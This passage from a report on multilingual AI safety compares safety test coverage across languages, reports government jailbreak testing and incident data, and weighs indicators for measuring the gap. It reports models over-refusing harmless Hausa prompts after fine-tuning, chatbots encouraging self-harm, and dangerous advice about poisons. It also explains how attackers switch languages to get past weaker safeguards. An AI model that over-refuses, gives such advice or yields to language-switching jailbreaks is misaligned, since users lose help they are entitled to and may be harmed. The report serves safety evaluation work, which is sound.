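The same guide gives Claude's scores on general knowledge questions in 15 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The scores come from Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of a standard test. The table shows six of the 15 languages.

| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | In the seven-language safety test? |
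|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% | Yes |
| Arabic | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% | Yes |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% | Yes |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% | No |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | No |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% | No |

The safety test omits nine of the 15 languages, including Spanish, German and Japanese, as well as Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, the three in which every model scored lowest. Smaller models fall furthest below their English scores. In Yoruba, Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower than in English, while Fable 5.2 scores only 1.5% lower.

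The difference in coverage is partly practical. Once someone has translated a knowledge test, a computer can use the answer key to score it in any language, but a person or an LLM judge has to read each answer to a safety test because there is no key.

High scores in Yoruba also make safety testing in Yoruba more urgent. A model that answers knowledge questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English is probably no longer protected by failing to understand harmful requests. It may also have become better at recognising harm, but a knowledge test doesn't measure this.

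### The values Claude expresses in 20 languages

Refusal tests cover only a small part of how a model treats its users. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined ordinary conversations instead. Anthropic sampled 309,815 claude.ai conversations in which users asked for help with something subjective, such as whether to take a new job. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages.

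Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy, were present in each conversation. The researchers then reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tended to occur together. To isolate the effect of language, they adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

| Scale | What it contrasts | Differences between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating the user, or guarding against risk | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
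| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement, or accuracy and precision | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigor in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining in depth, or doing only what the user asked | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Admitting uncertainty, or giving a polished answer | Candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Warmth and rigor varied the most across languages. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Such a difference could matter for safety if they were asking about a risky medical decision, but no refusal test would detect it.

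Anthropic doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or its training may have worked better in languages with more data. The company hasn't yet measured how the differences affect users.

The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in the values that Claude expressed. The labelling is another weakness, because Claude may label ordinary politeness in Arabic or Hindi as warmth, which would explain part of the measured difference between languages.

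Opus 4.6, one of the three models studied, gave its fewest unsafe answers in Arabic, so more deference in Arabic doesn't mean more help with harmful requests. The scale for deference and caution was one of the two that varied least between languages, and the study measured behaviour in everyday requests, not attempts at misuse.

### A joint test by nine governments' testers

Official testers have covered some languages missing from Anthropic's safety test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI safety institutes and similar offices. Testers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two open models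 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili (Kiswahili) and Telugu.

The full test had 699 prompts, 400 of which came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Another 48 about private and sensitive information came from a Japanese dataset, and 251 tested resistance to jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The institutes translated the prompts or had native speakers check machine translations, and put the datasets online. This made part of AILuminate available in nine more languages, but the exercise used its own scoring rules and the results aren't AILuminate grades.

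The published rates come from human judgements. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and some prompts were harmless, so not every unacceptable answer was harmful. Vij and colleagues name the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B but don't say which rate belongs to which model.

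Outside English, the two models did worst on jailbreak prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. The models' scores differed by up to 31 points in Swahili. Privacy was an exception to the general pattern, with English scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

Coverage was uneven. Cantonese had only 148 prompts and none were jailbreaks, the category where models did worst in other languages, so its fairly good results are incomplete. Most results come from a single run, though repeated runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent. In most languages, few people checked the answers. The models date from 2024, and Vij and colleagues present the findings mainly as lessons in how to test.

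### What the testers learned about testing

The LLM judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Swahili, it disagreed on at most 5%. The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the gap between English and any other language, so a test that relied on the judge alone could have ranked the languages differently.

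A shortage of web text doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. The institutes annotated different languages, and a strict team would disagree with a lenient judge more often than a lenient team would, so the judge's errors are hard to separate from the annotators' standards. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and this was the most common cause of disagreement.

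Politeness norms can also distort refusal counts. The annotators noted that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, models sometimes answered a harmful request by describing legal alternatives without saying no. A scoring rule that counts only explicit refusals would make the models seem more compliant than they were.

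The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt considered harmful in one country can be harmless in another. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The team had translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Machine translation also repeatedly produced Mandarin and simplified characters, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily.

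### Swahili in the test of agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports the network's third exercise, which tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. It analyses the leak and fraud tasks separately in Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. This is probably the agentic test whose Swahili part Onuoha and colleagues considered serious work.

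According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of which countries can test AI for themselves, Kenya's institute translated the dataset into Swahili and created ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought regional risks into the test. Its staff also annotated the results and helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests.

The automated scorers disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, although Swahili had been among the four languages with the least disagreement in the earlier exercise. A scorer that works acceptably on chat answers in a language may therefore be much less reliable on an agent's actions, but the two exercises also differed in other ways.

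Singapore supplied the annotation guides, led the analysis of leaks and fraud, and ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record of Kenya running a model or receiving computing resources, and no evidence that it could start another round of testing on its own. Kenya now has Swahili tasks and people who can score them, but it may still depend on another government to test the next model.

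## What does the gap mean for the people who use AI in these languages?

An unsafe answer in a test harms nobody. To estimate what a safety gap does to users, we can multiply three quantities:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is how much people use a system in a language, the failure rate is the share of uses that go wrong, and severity is the average damage per failure. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recommend separating similar factors when studying real incidents, arguing that a raw count mixes how readily people report harm, how widely they use a system, and how often it causes harm per use.

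The table shows an example with invented numbers.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's traffic | 80% | 5% |
| Failure rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Failures per million messages in all languages | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Share of the two languages' failures | 73% | 27% |

Language B has about 6% of the two languages' combined traffic but 27% of their failures. If its failures were also twice as severe, perhaps because its speakers had fewer ways to check an answer, it would account for 43% of the harm.

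A benchmark's unsafe-response rate applies only to harmful requests, so we should multiply it by the number of harmful requests, not by all traffic. If 50,000 of a million messages to the chatbot were in language B, and one in 1,000 of those were a harmful request, there would be 50 harmful requests in that language. A 3% unsafe-response rate would then produce 1.5 harmful answers, whereas applying the rate to all 50,000 messages would give 1,500.

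Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users asked chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, but total harm grew because use grew faster than the rate fell. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and they don't separate languages. Repeating the calculation for Spanish would require the number of such conversations in Spanish and their failure rate.

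### Ordinary users and malicious users

Deng and colleagues, who created MultiJail, distinguished unintentional from intentional risk, as Lemofouet and colleagues note in their review. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine in Hausa faces whatever failures the model has in Hausa, so the unintentional risk falls on people who use the language. But a person who intentionally seeks help with a crime can write in any language, with translation software if necessary, and has a reason to choose the one with the weakest safeguards. Weak safeguards in one language therefore matter to everyone, because the victim may never have used that language or the chatbot.

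Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in each of nine languages and to 10% in a tenth. A malicious user who tried every language would succeed with at least 10% of requests, and with about 18% if failures in different languages were independent. The true figure would probably be in between, because a request that succeeds in one language is more likely to succeed in another. Yong and colleagues combined several languages in this way to get the 79% they reported for GPT-4, so that figure is a better guide to the risk from such a user than to the risk for someone who uses only one of those languages.

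The two risks can lead to different priorities. In the invented example, halving the failure rate in language A would prevent 2,000 failures per million messages, while eliminating every failure in language B would prevent 1,500. But the improvement in A would do little to stop a malicious user who could switch to B.

To protect ordinary users, developers need to test everyday questions in the languages people use most, with help from speakers who know the local products and euphemisms. To limit misuse, they need a minimum level of protection in every language the model understands, even those with almost no users. They could translate messages into English before a guard model checks them. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of toxicity detection in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Blocking a language would also limit misuse, but it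 would leave its speakers without a service.

Weak safeguards in a language endanger its speakers even if they never use a chatbot, because other people can use AI against them. A scammer who targets Hausa speakers, for example, needs convincing Hausa, and a model with weak safeguards in that language is more likely to write the scam.

Malicious use is also harder to measure. Measuring exposure to it requires counting attempts, but attackers don't announce them and failed ones usually go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

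### Usage by language

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Fewer of the main safety datasets include Portuguese than French, even though more ChatGPT users write mainly in Portuguese.

OpenAI also found that, among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Uzbek and Kazakh are Central Asian languages, a group that Mustafa and Wu found largely absent from native-authored safety tests.

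These figures cover only adults with individual accounts, and each person is counted under the language they use in the most messages. Someone who writes six messages in English for every four in Hausa counts as an English user. A language's share of users can also differ from its share of traffic, because some people send far more messages than others. Openly released conversation logs could provide more detail, but people who agree to share their chats may not be typical users.

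OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by the number of messages sent per person. Such a ranking can't show how many of Nigeria's messages are in Hausa, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin or English.

Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. The ratio was 8 for lower-middle-income countries and 3 for upper-middle-income ones. They note that part of the difference arises because people in some countries, notably China, mostly use other companies' products.

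Total use is less concentrated than use per person because middle-income countries have large populations. These countries accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

The World Bank article *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. This measures the supply of text, not how many people use AI in each language.

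### When researchers infer language from country

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much language itself holds back AI use. They used Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and economies. In 2025, this share averaged 9.9% in countries they classed as low-resource by language and 21.3% in the others.

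Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age removed most of that difference. The remaining gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of the low-resource group's level of use (95% interval 4% to 38%). Two of the study's three alternative methods gave intervals that just included zero. The study therefore supports an effect of language, but leaves its size very uncertain.

The country labels are also a problem. Misra and colleagues had GPT-5 identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, then labelled the country by how much text exists in that language. Kenya is labelled "high-resource" and Tanzania "low-resource", although Swahili is widely spoken in both. Nigeria is also "high-resource", which puts millions of Hausa and Yoruba speakers in the comparison group. Indonesia is "low-resource", even though the study lists Indonesian as a mid-resource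 language.

Misra and colleagues report similar or larger effects when they classify countries in other ways. But a single label per country can't show how use differs between languages within Nigeria or India, and they acknowledge that reliable data on second languages are often missing.

Even data on individual messages misses some use by speakers of these languages. A Yoruba speaker who finds that a chatbot works better in English may use English for everything. Exposure in Yoruba is then low partly because the answers in Yoruba are poor, and better answers would increase it. Another speaker might use separate software to translate questions into English and answers back into Yoruba. The chatbot company would record an English conversation, but a mistranslated dose could still harm the user. Testing the chatbot in either language would miss that error.

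### Dangerous advice in Hausa

*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) gives an example of how an ordinary user could come to harm. In Hausa, the model treated a common insecticide and a rat poison as safe for people to consume. In a survey of 61 people, 98% identified the products as toxic, and the rest didn't know them.

In the published answers, the model described the insecticide as moringa leaves and the rat poison as a kind of locust, which suggests that it misinterpreted the local product names. Benchmarks that count refusals of harmful requests would probably miss this failure, because asking how a product affects health is not a harmful request.

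The example comes from a red-teaming competition entry, and the study doesn't report that anyone followed the advice. Inuwa-Dutse asked about the products' benefits, which invited a positive answer, and didn't run a matching test in English. Lemofouet and colleagues' review describes the model as "deployed in Hausa", but Inuwa-Dutse tested it on a public demo website. The study also rates the breadth of harm by the number of Hausa speakers, although exposure depends on how many of them use this model.

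Recorded AI incidents include harm outside English. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. The entries include a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex that gave racist and pro-violence replies, fake nude images of girls in a Spanish town, and a French woman who reportedly sent $850,000 to scammers posing as Brad Pitt. These cases don't establish that weaker safeguards in Russian, Spanish or French caused the harm, and all three languages have plenty of web text.

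### Why incident records undercount

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps an incident must pass to enter a public database: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. Small disadvantages at each step can compound. If 80% of incidents passed each step in one language and 50% did in another, 26% of incidents in the first language would reach the database, compared with 1.6% in the second. The first language would appear to have about 17 times as many incidents even if the true numbers were equal.

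One of these disadvantages is that the databases depend on news in English. Richards and colleagues report that entries in the AI Incident Database come "almost exclusively from media reports in English". According to Mengesha and colleagues, some contributors use Google Translate to cover sources in other languages, but most submit articles they happen to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. Its supplier processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models pick out incidents from the articles about AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the articles come from "reputable international news outlets" and that the results probably represent only a subset of incidents worldwide. The monitor could easily miss a harm reported only on local radio or in a small Hausa newspaper.

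*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on both of these databases and a third, AIAAIC. It describes all three as relying mainly on English-language sources. Three countries account for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* also states that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, citing *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Allaham and colleagues do say that incident databases depend on news coverage, but the English-only material is their own sample of articles about AI, which is better evidence of a related problem.

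A search in English can miss whole regions. The sample from Allaham and colleagues contains 42,853 articles from 27 countries, but none from Latin America, although Spanish and Portuguese are the leading non-English languages on ChatGPT. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls, which is another source of bias.

News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events. Someone who becomes ill after following a chatbot's bad advice may never connect the two, and a journalist is unlikely to hear about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes a similar point about harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence.

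Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends rather than totals, because a reporting bias that stays constant largely cancels out. This could help researchers track harm in Hausa from one year to the next. It doesn't help them compare Hausa with English in the same year, because the reporting bias differs between the two languages.

### Reasons to expect less harm

Low usage limits total harm in some languages. Less than 1% of ChatGPT usage comes from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). But most speakers of many low-resource languages live in middle-income countries, and a small share of a very large service's users can still be many people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a language with one million weekly users would have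 about 1,500 such users each week.

Poor answers may also be of little use to wrongdoers. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. An LLM judge rated every answer safe, but it also rated 96.2% of them as poor Hausa, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt.

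Ordinary users would also have gained little. On 200 harmless prompts, the model scored only 0.256 for helpfulness, on a scale where 1 means every answer is helpful. Weak language skills can therefore reduce the risk of misuse while increasing the risk of bad advice, as with the pesticide answers. Claude's recent scores in Yoruba suggest that the protection against misuse is likely to fade as models improve.

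The strongest reason for optimism is that safety training often carries over to other languages, as in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite a method that transferred safe behaviour from English to Swahili and Yoruba without example answers in either language. A developer that fixes a widely recognised harm in English may therefore also protect users of many other languages.

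This is less likely to work for local harms. Teaching a model in English that rat poison is dangerous won't help if it misreads the poison's Hausa name as the word for a locust. Someone has to report the problem first, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* argues that whether developers hear about a failure depends on who reports it, in what language and to which institution. So faster updates mostly protect against harms that developers already know about.

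The same paper offers a precedent from medicine. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers had documented the problem years earlier, but it had not been fixed.

Local adaptation could catch failures that developers elsewhere miss, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) urges countries to adapt AI to their own languages and institutions. But Lemofouet and colleagues' review cites evidence that adapting a model by training it on a new language can weaken its safeguards, even when the training data are harmless.

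Their Hausa experiment shows another possible problem. After training on 3,000 corrected examples, the model wrote better refusals, but the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 9.6% to 40.5%. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations reduced this share to 24.5%. Further training to prefer some answers over others reduced it to 11.0%, but nearly all the refusals were again in poor Hausa. All these scores come from an LLM judge, so Hausa speakers might rate the answers differently.

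## Which indicators measure the gap best?

No single indicator measures the gap well for every purpose. Counts of papers and datasets show which languages researchers have studied, while test scores show how a model behaves. A good indicator would track how safe models are, be hard to improve without improving safety, cost little, and work for languages with no test data. Each candidate below fails to meet at least one of these criteria.

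| Indicator | Tracks real safety? | Easiest way to game it | Cost | Languages with no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per language | Hardly | Add languages to one broad paper | Moderate, since people must read the papers | Count as zero |
| Papers per million speakers | Hardly | The same | Moderate | Count as zero |
| Datasets per language | Weakly | Machine-translate one dataset | Low | Count as zero |
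| Share of native-authored prompts | No, it describes the test | Define "native" loosely | Moderate | Undefined |
| Slice quality scores | No, they describe the test | Score leniently | High | Undefined |
| Safety-tested languages as a share of supported ones | Weakly | List fewer supported languages | Low for developers | Show up as untested |
| Share of web text | Weakly | Hard to game | Almost none | Works for languages that web archives detect |
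| Average score | Yes, for the languages tested | Leave out difficult languages | High | Left out |
| Worst-case score | Yes, for one language | Leave out the worst language | High | Left out |
| Speaker-weighted score | Yes, for large languages | Improve only large languages | High | Left out, or given a misleading zero |
| Gini coefficient of test scores | No, it measures only spread | Make every language equally unsafe | Low once scores exist | Left out, or given a misleading zero |

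### Counting research and test data

A count of papers reflects money as well as need. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of language technology papers about it better than the number of users did. They also found that papers covering more languages didn't attract more citations, so researchers have little academic incentive to widen their coverage.

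Dividing the number of models for a language by its number of speakers makes neglect of large languages easier to see. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million, so Breton had roughly 155 times as many per speaker.

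The number of safety papers per million speakers is erratic for small languages. One paper on a language with 5,000 speakers gives a ratio of 200, which would put that language far ahead of any major one. A ranking by this ratio should therefore leave out very small languages or list them separately.

The number of datasets is a closer indicator of safety than the number of papers, but it is easier to increase. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that two recent guard models have reported coverage of 17 and 119 languages, and that their multilingual data relies substantially on machine-translated English safety data. Occhini and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for coverage figures that rise while people still get poor service in their language.

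One remedy is to divide each dataset's count among its languages, so that a dataset in 30 languages adds one thirtieth to each. Another is to count single-language resources separately, as Occhini and colleagues did in one of their checks.

The share of native-authored prompts helps describe a test, but "native-authored" needs a strict definition. For *XL-SafetyBench*, language models wrote requests directly in each country's language, and two native speakers per country chose the best. A developer could easily count these prompts as native-authored because they weren't translated, even though native speakers didn't write them.

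Involving native speakers does not guarantee quality either. Native speakers translated MultiJail, yet Zhang and colleagues report notable problems or worse in 11% of the translations that other native speakers checked. Slice quality scores could reveal such problems, but Mustafa and Wu's two scorers often disagreed, so these scores are better for finding weak data than for ranking datasets.

The share of supported languages that a developer has tested for safety depends on what counts as "supported". Anthropic reported safety tests of Claude in seven languages. That is 17% of the 42 languages in its widest knowledge test. Its guide for developers lists only 15 languages, and the safety tests cover six of them, or 40%. A company could raise its share just by shortening its list of supported languages.

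People may also use a model in languages that are not on that list. Yong and colleagues point out that Meta reported red-teaming Llama 3 in eight languages, and others then adapted the model for Indonesian, which was not one of the eight.

### Indicators for untested languages

A language's share of web text is easy to look up, and some evidence suggests that it tracks how safely models behave in that language. Zhang and colleagues used their item response model to estimate what percentage of MultiJail prompts were harder for models to handle safely in each language than in English. The figure was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a test of 12 Indic languages in which safety fell consistently as resources fell.

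But many models in the same study by Zhang and colleagues were least safe in English. A language's share of web text also can't show which model is safer. That share is most useful for deciding which languages to test first.

Translation quality may be a better stand-in because it measures a particular model. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 open models' translation quality, measured on datasets that cover about 200 languages, with their scores on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, translation quality correlated at 0.94 with reading comprehension across 115 languages.

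None of the nine tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. Translation quality also correlated less strongly (a median of 0.62) with results on a test that emphasises regional knowledge, so it may be a poor guide to local harms. It would be mainly useful for finding languages that a model understands well but that nobody has tested for safety.

### Weighting languages by their speakers

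An ordinary average gives every language the same weight. Blasi and colleagues proposed a weighted score that can also take account of how many people speak each one:

weighted score = sum of (w × u) over all languages, where w = n^k / (sum of n^k over all languages)

Here *u* is how well the technology works in a language, as a share of the best possible performance, and *n* is the number of speakers. The exponent *k* ranges from 0, where all languages count equally, to 1, where all speakers count equally. A language with 100 million speakers has 100 times the weight of one with 1 million if *k* is 1, and about six times the weight if *k* is 0.4.

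The choice of *k* changes which languages seem most in need of work. When Blasi and colleagues set it near 1, the priorities were very large languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. At intermediate values, the priorities were Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology. Near 0, they were small Indigenous languages such as Warlpiri in Australia.

*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses a value of 0.4 to rank the languages that technology serves worst. No technical method can determine the correct value, because the choice expresses a view about whether fairness is owed to languages or to people.

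For safety, *u* could be the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmlessly. Counting each language's users instead of its speakers would make the score reflect actual harm more closely. If *k* is 1 and users in every language send harmful requests equally often, then 100% minus the weighted score is the share of all harmful requests that the model answers harmfully.

### One set of scores, several winners

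Wang and colleagues' 2023 XSafety results can show how much the choice of summary indicator matters. The models are long out of date, so their scores only illustrate the arithmetic here. Each harmlessness score is 100 minus the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.0 | 89.7 | 9.3 |
| Chinese | 91.9 | 78.4 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 91.5 | 85.7 | 5.8 |
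| Arabic | 90.8 | 82.6 | 8.2 |
| Russian | 87.5 | 85.9 | 1.6 |
| French | 86.3 | 84.6 | 1.7 |
| German | 85.3 | 83.6 | 1.7 |
| Hindi | 81.7 | 83.0 | −1.3 |
| Japanese | 79.0 | 70.1 | 8.9 |
| Bengali | 62.6 | 78.1 | −15.5 |
| Average | 85.56 | 82.17 | 3.39 |
| Worst case | 62.6 | 70.1 | −7.5 |

ChatGPT leads on the average and in eight of the ten languages, but PaLM-2 wins on the worst case.

Weighting each language by its number of speakers would increase ChatGPT's lead, because English and Chinese have the most speakers and ChatGPT is far ahead in both. PaLM-2 would still be safer for Bengali speakers.

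The result changes if we count only people in India. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists 691.6 million speakers of Hindi there, 128.5 million of English and 107.4 million of Bengali. These figures include second and third languages, so they count many people more than once. Applying the weighted score to these three languages gives the following results.

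| Power (*k*) | Weight of Bengali | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 1 | 12% | 81.9 | 83.4 |

PaLM-2 ranks first at every value of *k*, so in this example the choice of languages matters more than the weights. The weights do affect how much a failure in one language shows in the score. A 10-point drop in Bengali would lower the score by 3.3 points with equal weights but only 1.2 points when *k* is 1.

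The average and the worst case can also rank newer models differently. On *XL-SafetyBench*, which uses adversarial prompts written for ten countries, attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 43.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.1% for GPT-5.4. Both models did worst on the prompts for the United Arab Emirates, at 78.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63.8% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also did worst there. Because each country has different prompts, the Emirati ones may simply be harder.

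### Why a worst-case score needs checking

The worst-case score that Yong and colleagues recommend also has a weakness. It depends only on the lowest-scoring language, so one badly translated set of prompts can determine the result.

Leaving a language out of a benchmark can change the results. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's worst score on XSafety would rise from 62.6 to 79.0, and ChatGPT would beat PaLM-2 on both measures.

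Unsupported languages cause a similar problem. XSafety has no scores for Llama-2 in Arabic or Bengali because the model doesn't support them, so Llama-2's worst case of 63.5 covers only eight languages. On those eight languages, Vicuna's worst case would be 36.8 instead of 18.4. Excluding unsupported languages is fair to the developer, but people may still use the model in those languages.

The judge's errors matter too. For most of XSafety, ChatGPT itself judged the answers after Google Translate translated them into English. In a check of 1,400 cases, people found it right 88.5% of the time. Its 11.5% error rate is larger than the 7.5-point difference between the two models' worst scores.

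Even with perfect translation and judging, chance makes the worst-scoring language look worse than it is. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures of differences between groups overstate the true differences, especially when some groups are small.

Suppose a model's true unsafe-response rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and a developer tests 100 prompts per language. The highest measured rate will average about 15%, and the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 9 points, despite there being no real gap. With 50 languages, the highest rate will average about 17%. Publishing only the worst score therefore penalises developers who test more languages.

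Lum and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much of the variation between groups comes from sampling and subtracting it. When they tested this on a real income dataset, differences that had seemed statistically significant no longer were. They also warn against dropping small groups, since that can hide the people a system serves worst. It is better to collect more prompts in the languages that have few.

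*XL-SafetyBench* also reports how often a model gave an irrelevant or incoherent reply, to separate refusals from failures to understand. Across 27 models built for particular countries or regions, this rate correlated at −0.81 with the rate of successful attacks. Some of the models that seemed to resist attacks best often failed to answer at all.

### Concentration measures

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly languages share a total. It is 0 if every language has the same amount and approaches 1 if one language has everything. Song and colleagues give the formula

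G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × (sum of (n + 1 − i) × y_i) / (sum of y_i)]

where *n* is the number of languages and *y_i* is the amount for the *i*-th language, counting from the lowest. If four languages had 0, 0, 0 and 8 safety papers, G would be 0.75. If each had two, it would be 0.

The Gini coefficient suits counts of papers, datasets or models. Occhini and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.910 for models per language on Hugging Face, and 0.966 when they left out multilingual models. The increase shows how much multilingual models contribute to the apparent coverage of smaller languages. Repeating this calculation each year for safety datasets, with a fixed list of languages, would show whether test data was spreading across languages or just growing in those that already had the most.

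The list of languages strongly affects G. Song and colleagues used 6,671 languages and gave a score of zero to those without a dataset, so all their values were close to 1. If a technology works equally well in some languages and scores zero in the rest, G is 1 minus the share of languages in which it works. Going from 10 of the 6,671 languages to 100 would therefore reduce G only from 0.9985 to 0.9850, which few readers would recognize as a tenfold increase in coverage.

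The Gini coefficient is a poor measure of safety when applied to test scores. A model with unsafe-response rates of 1% and 2% in two languages has the same coefficient as one with rates of 20% and 40%. A model that answered every harmful request in every language would have a coefficient of 0, which indicates perfect equality.

The coefficient also depends on whether we count safe or unsafe answers. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025) discuss this problem for health statistics in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, where counting unvaccinated instead of vaccinated children can change which country seems more unequal. The same thing happens with Anthropic's results for Claude in seven languages.

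| Model | Gini coefficient of safe answers | Gini coefficient of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0011 | 0.30 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0029 | 0.14 |

Opus is more equal across languages when we count safe responses than when we count unsafe ones. Its unsafe-response rates were all below 1%, so the differences between them were tiny in percentage points, but they were large in relative terms.

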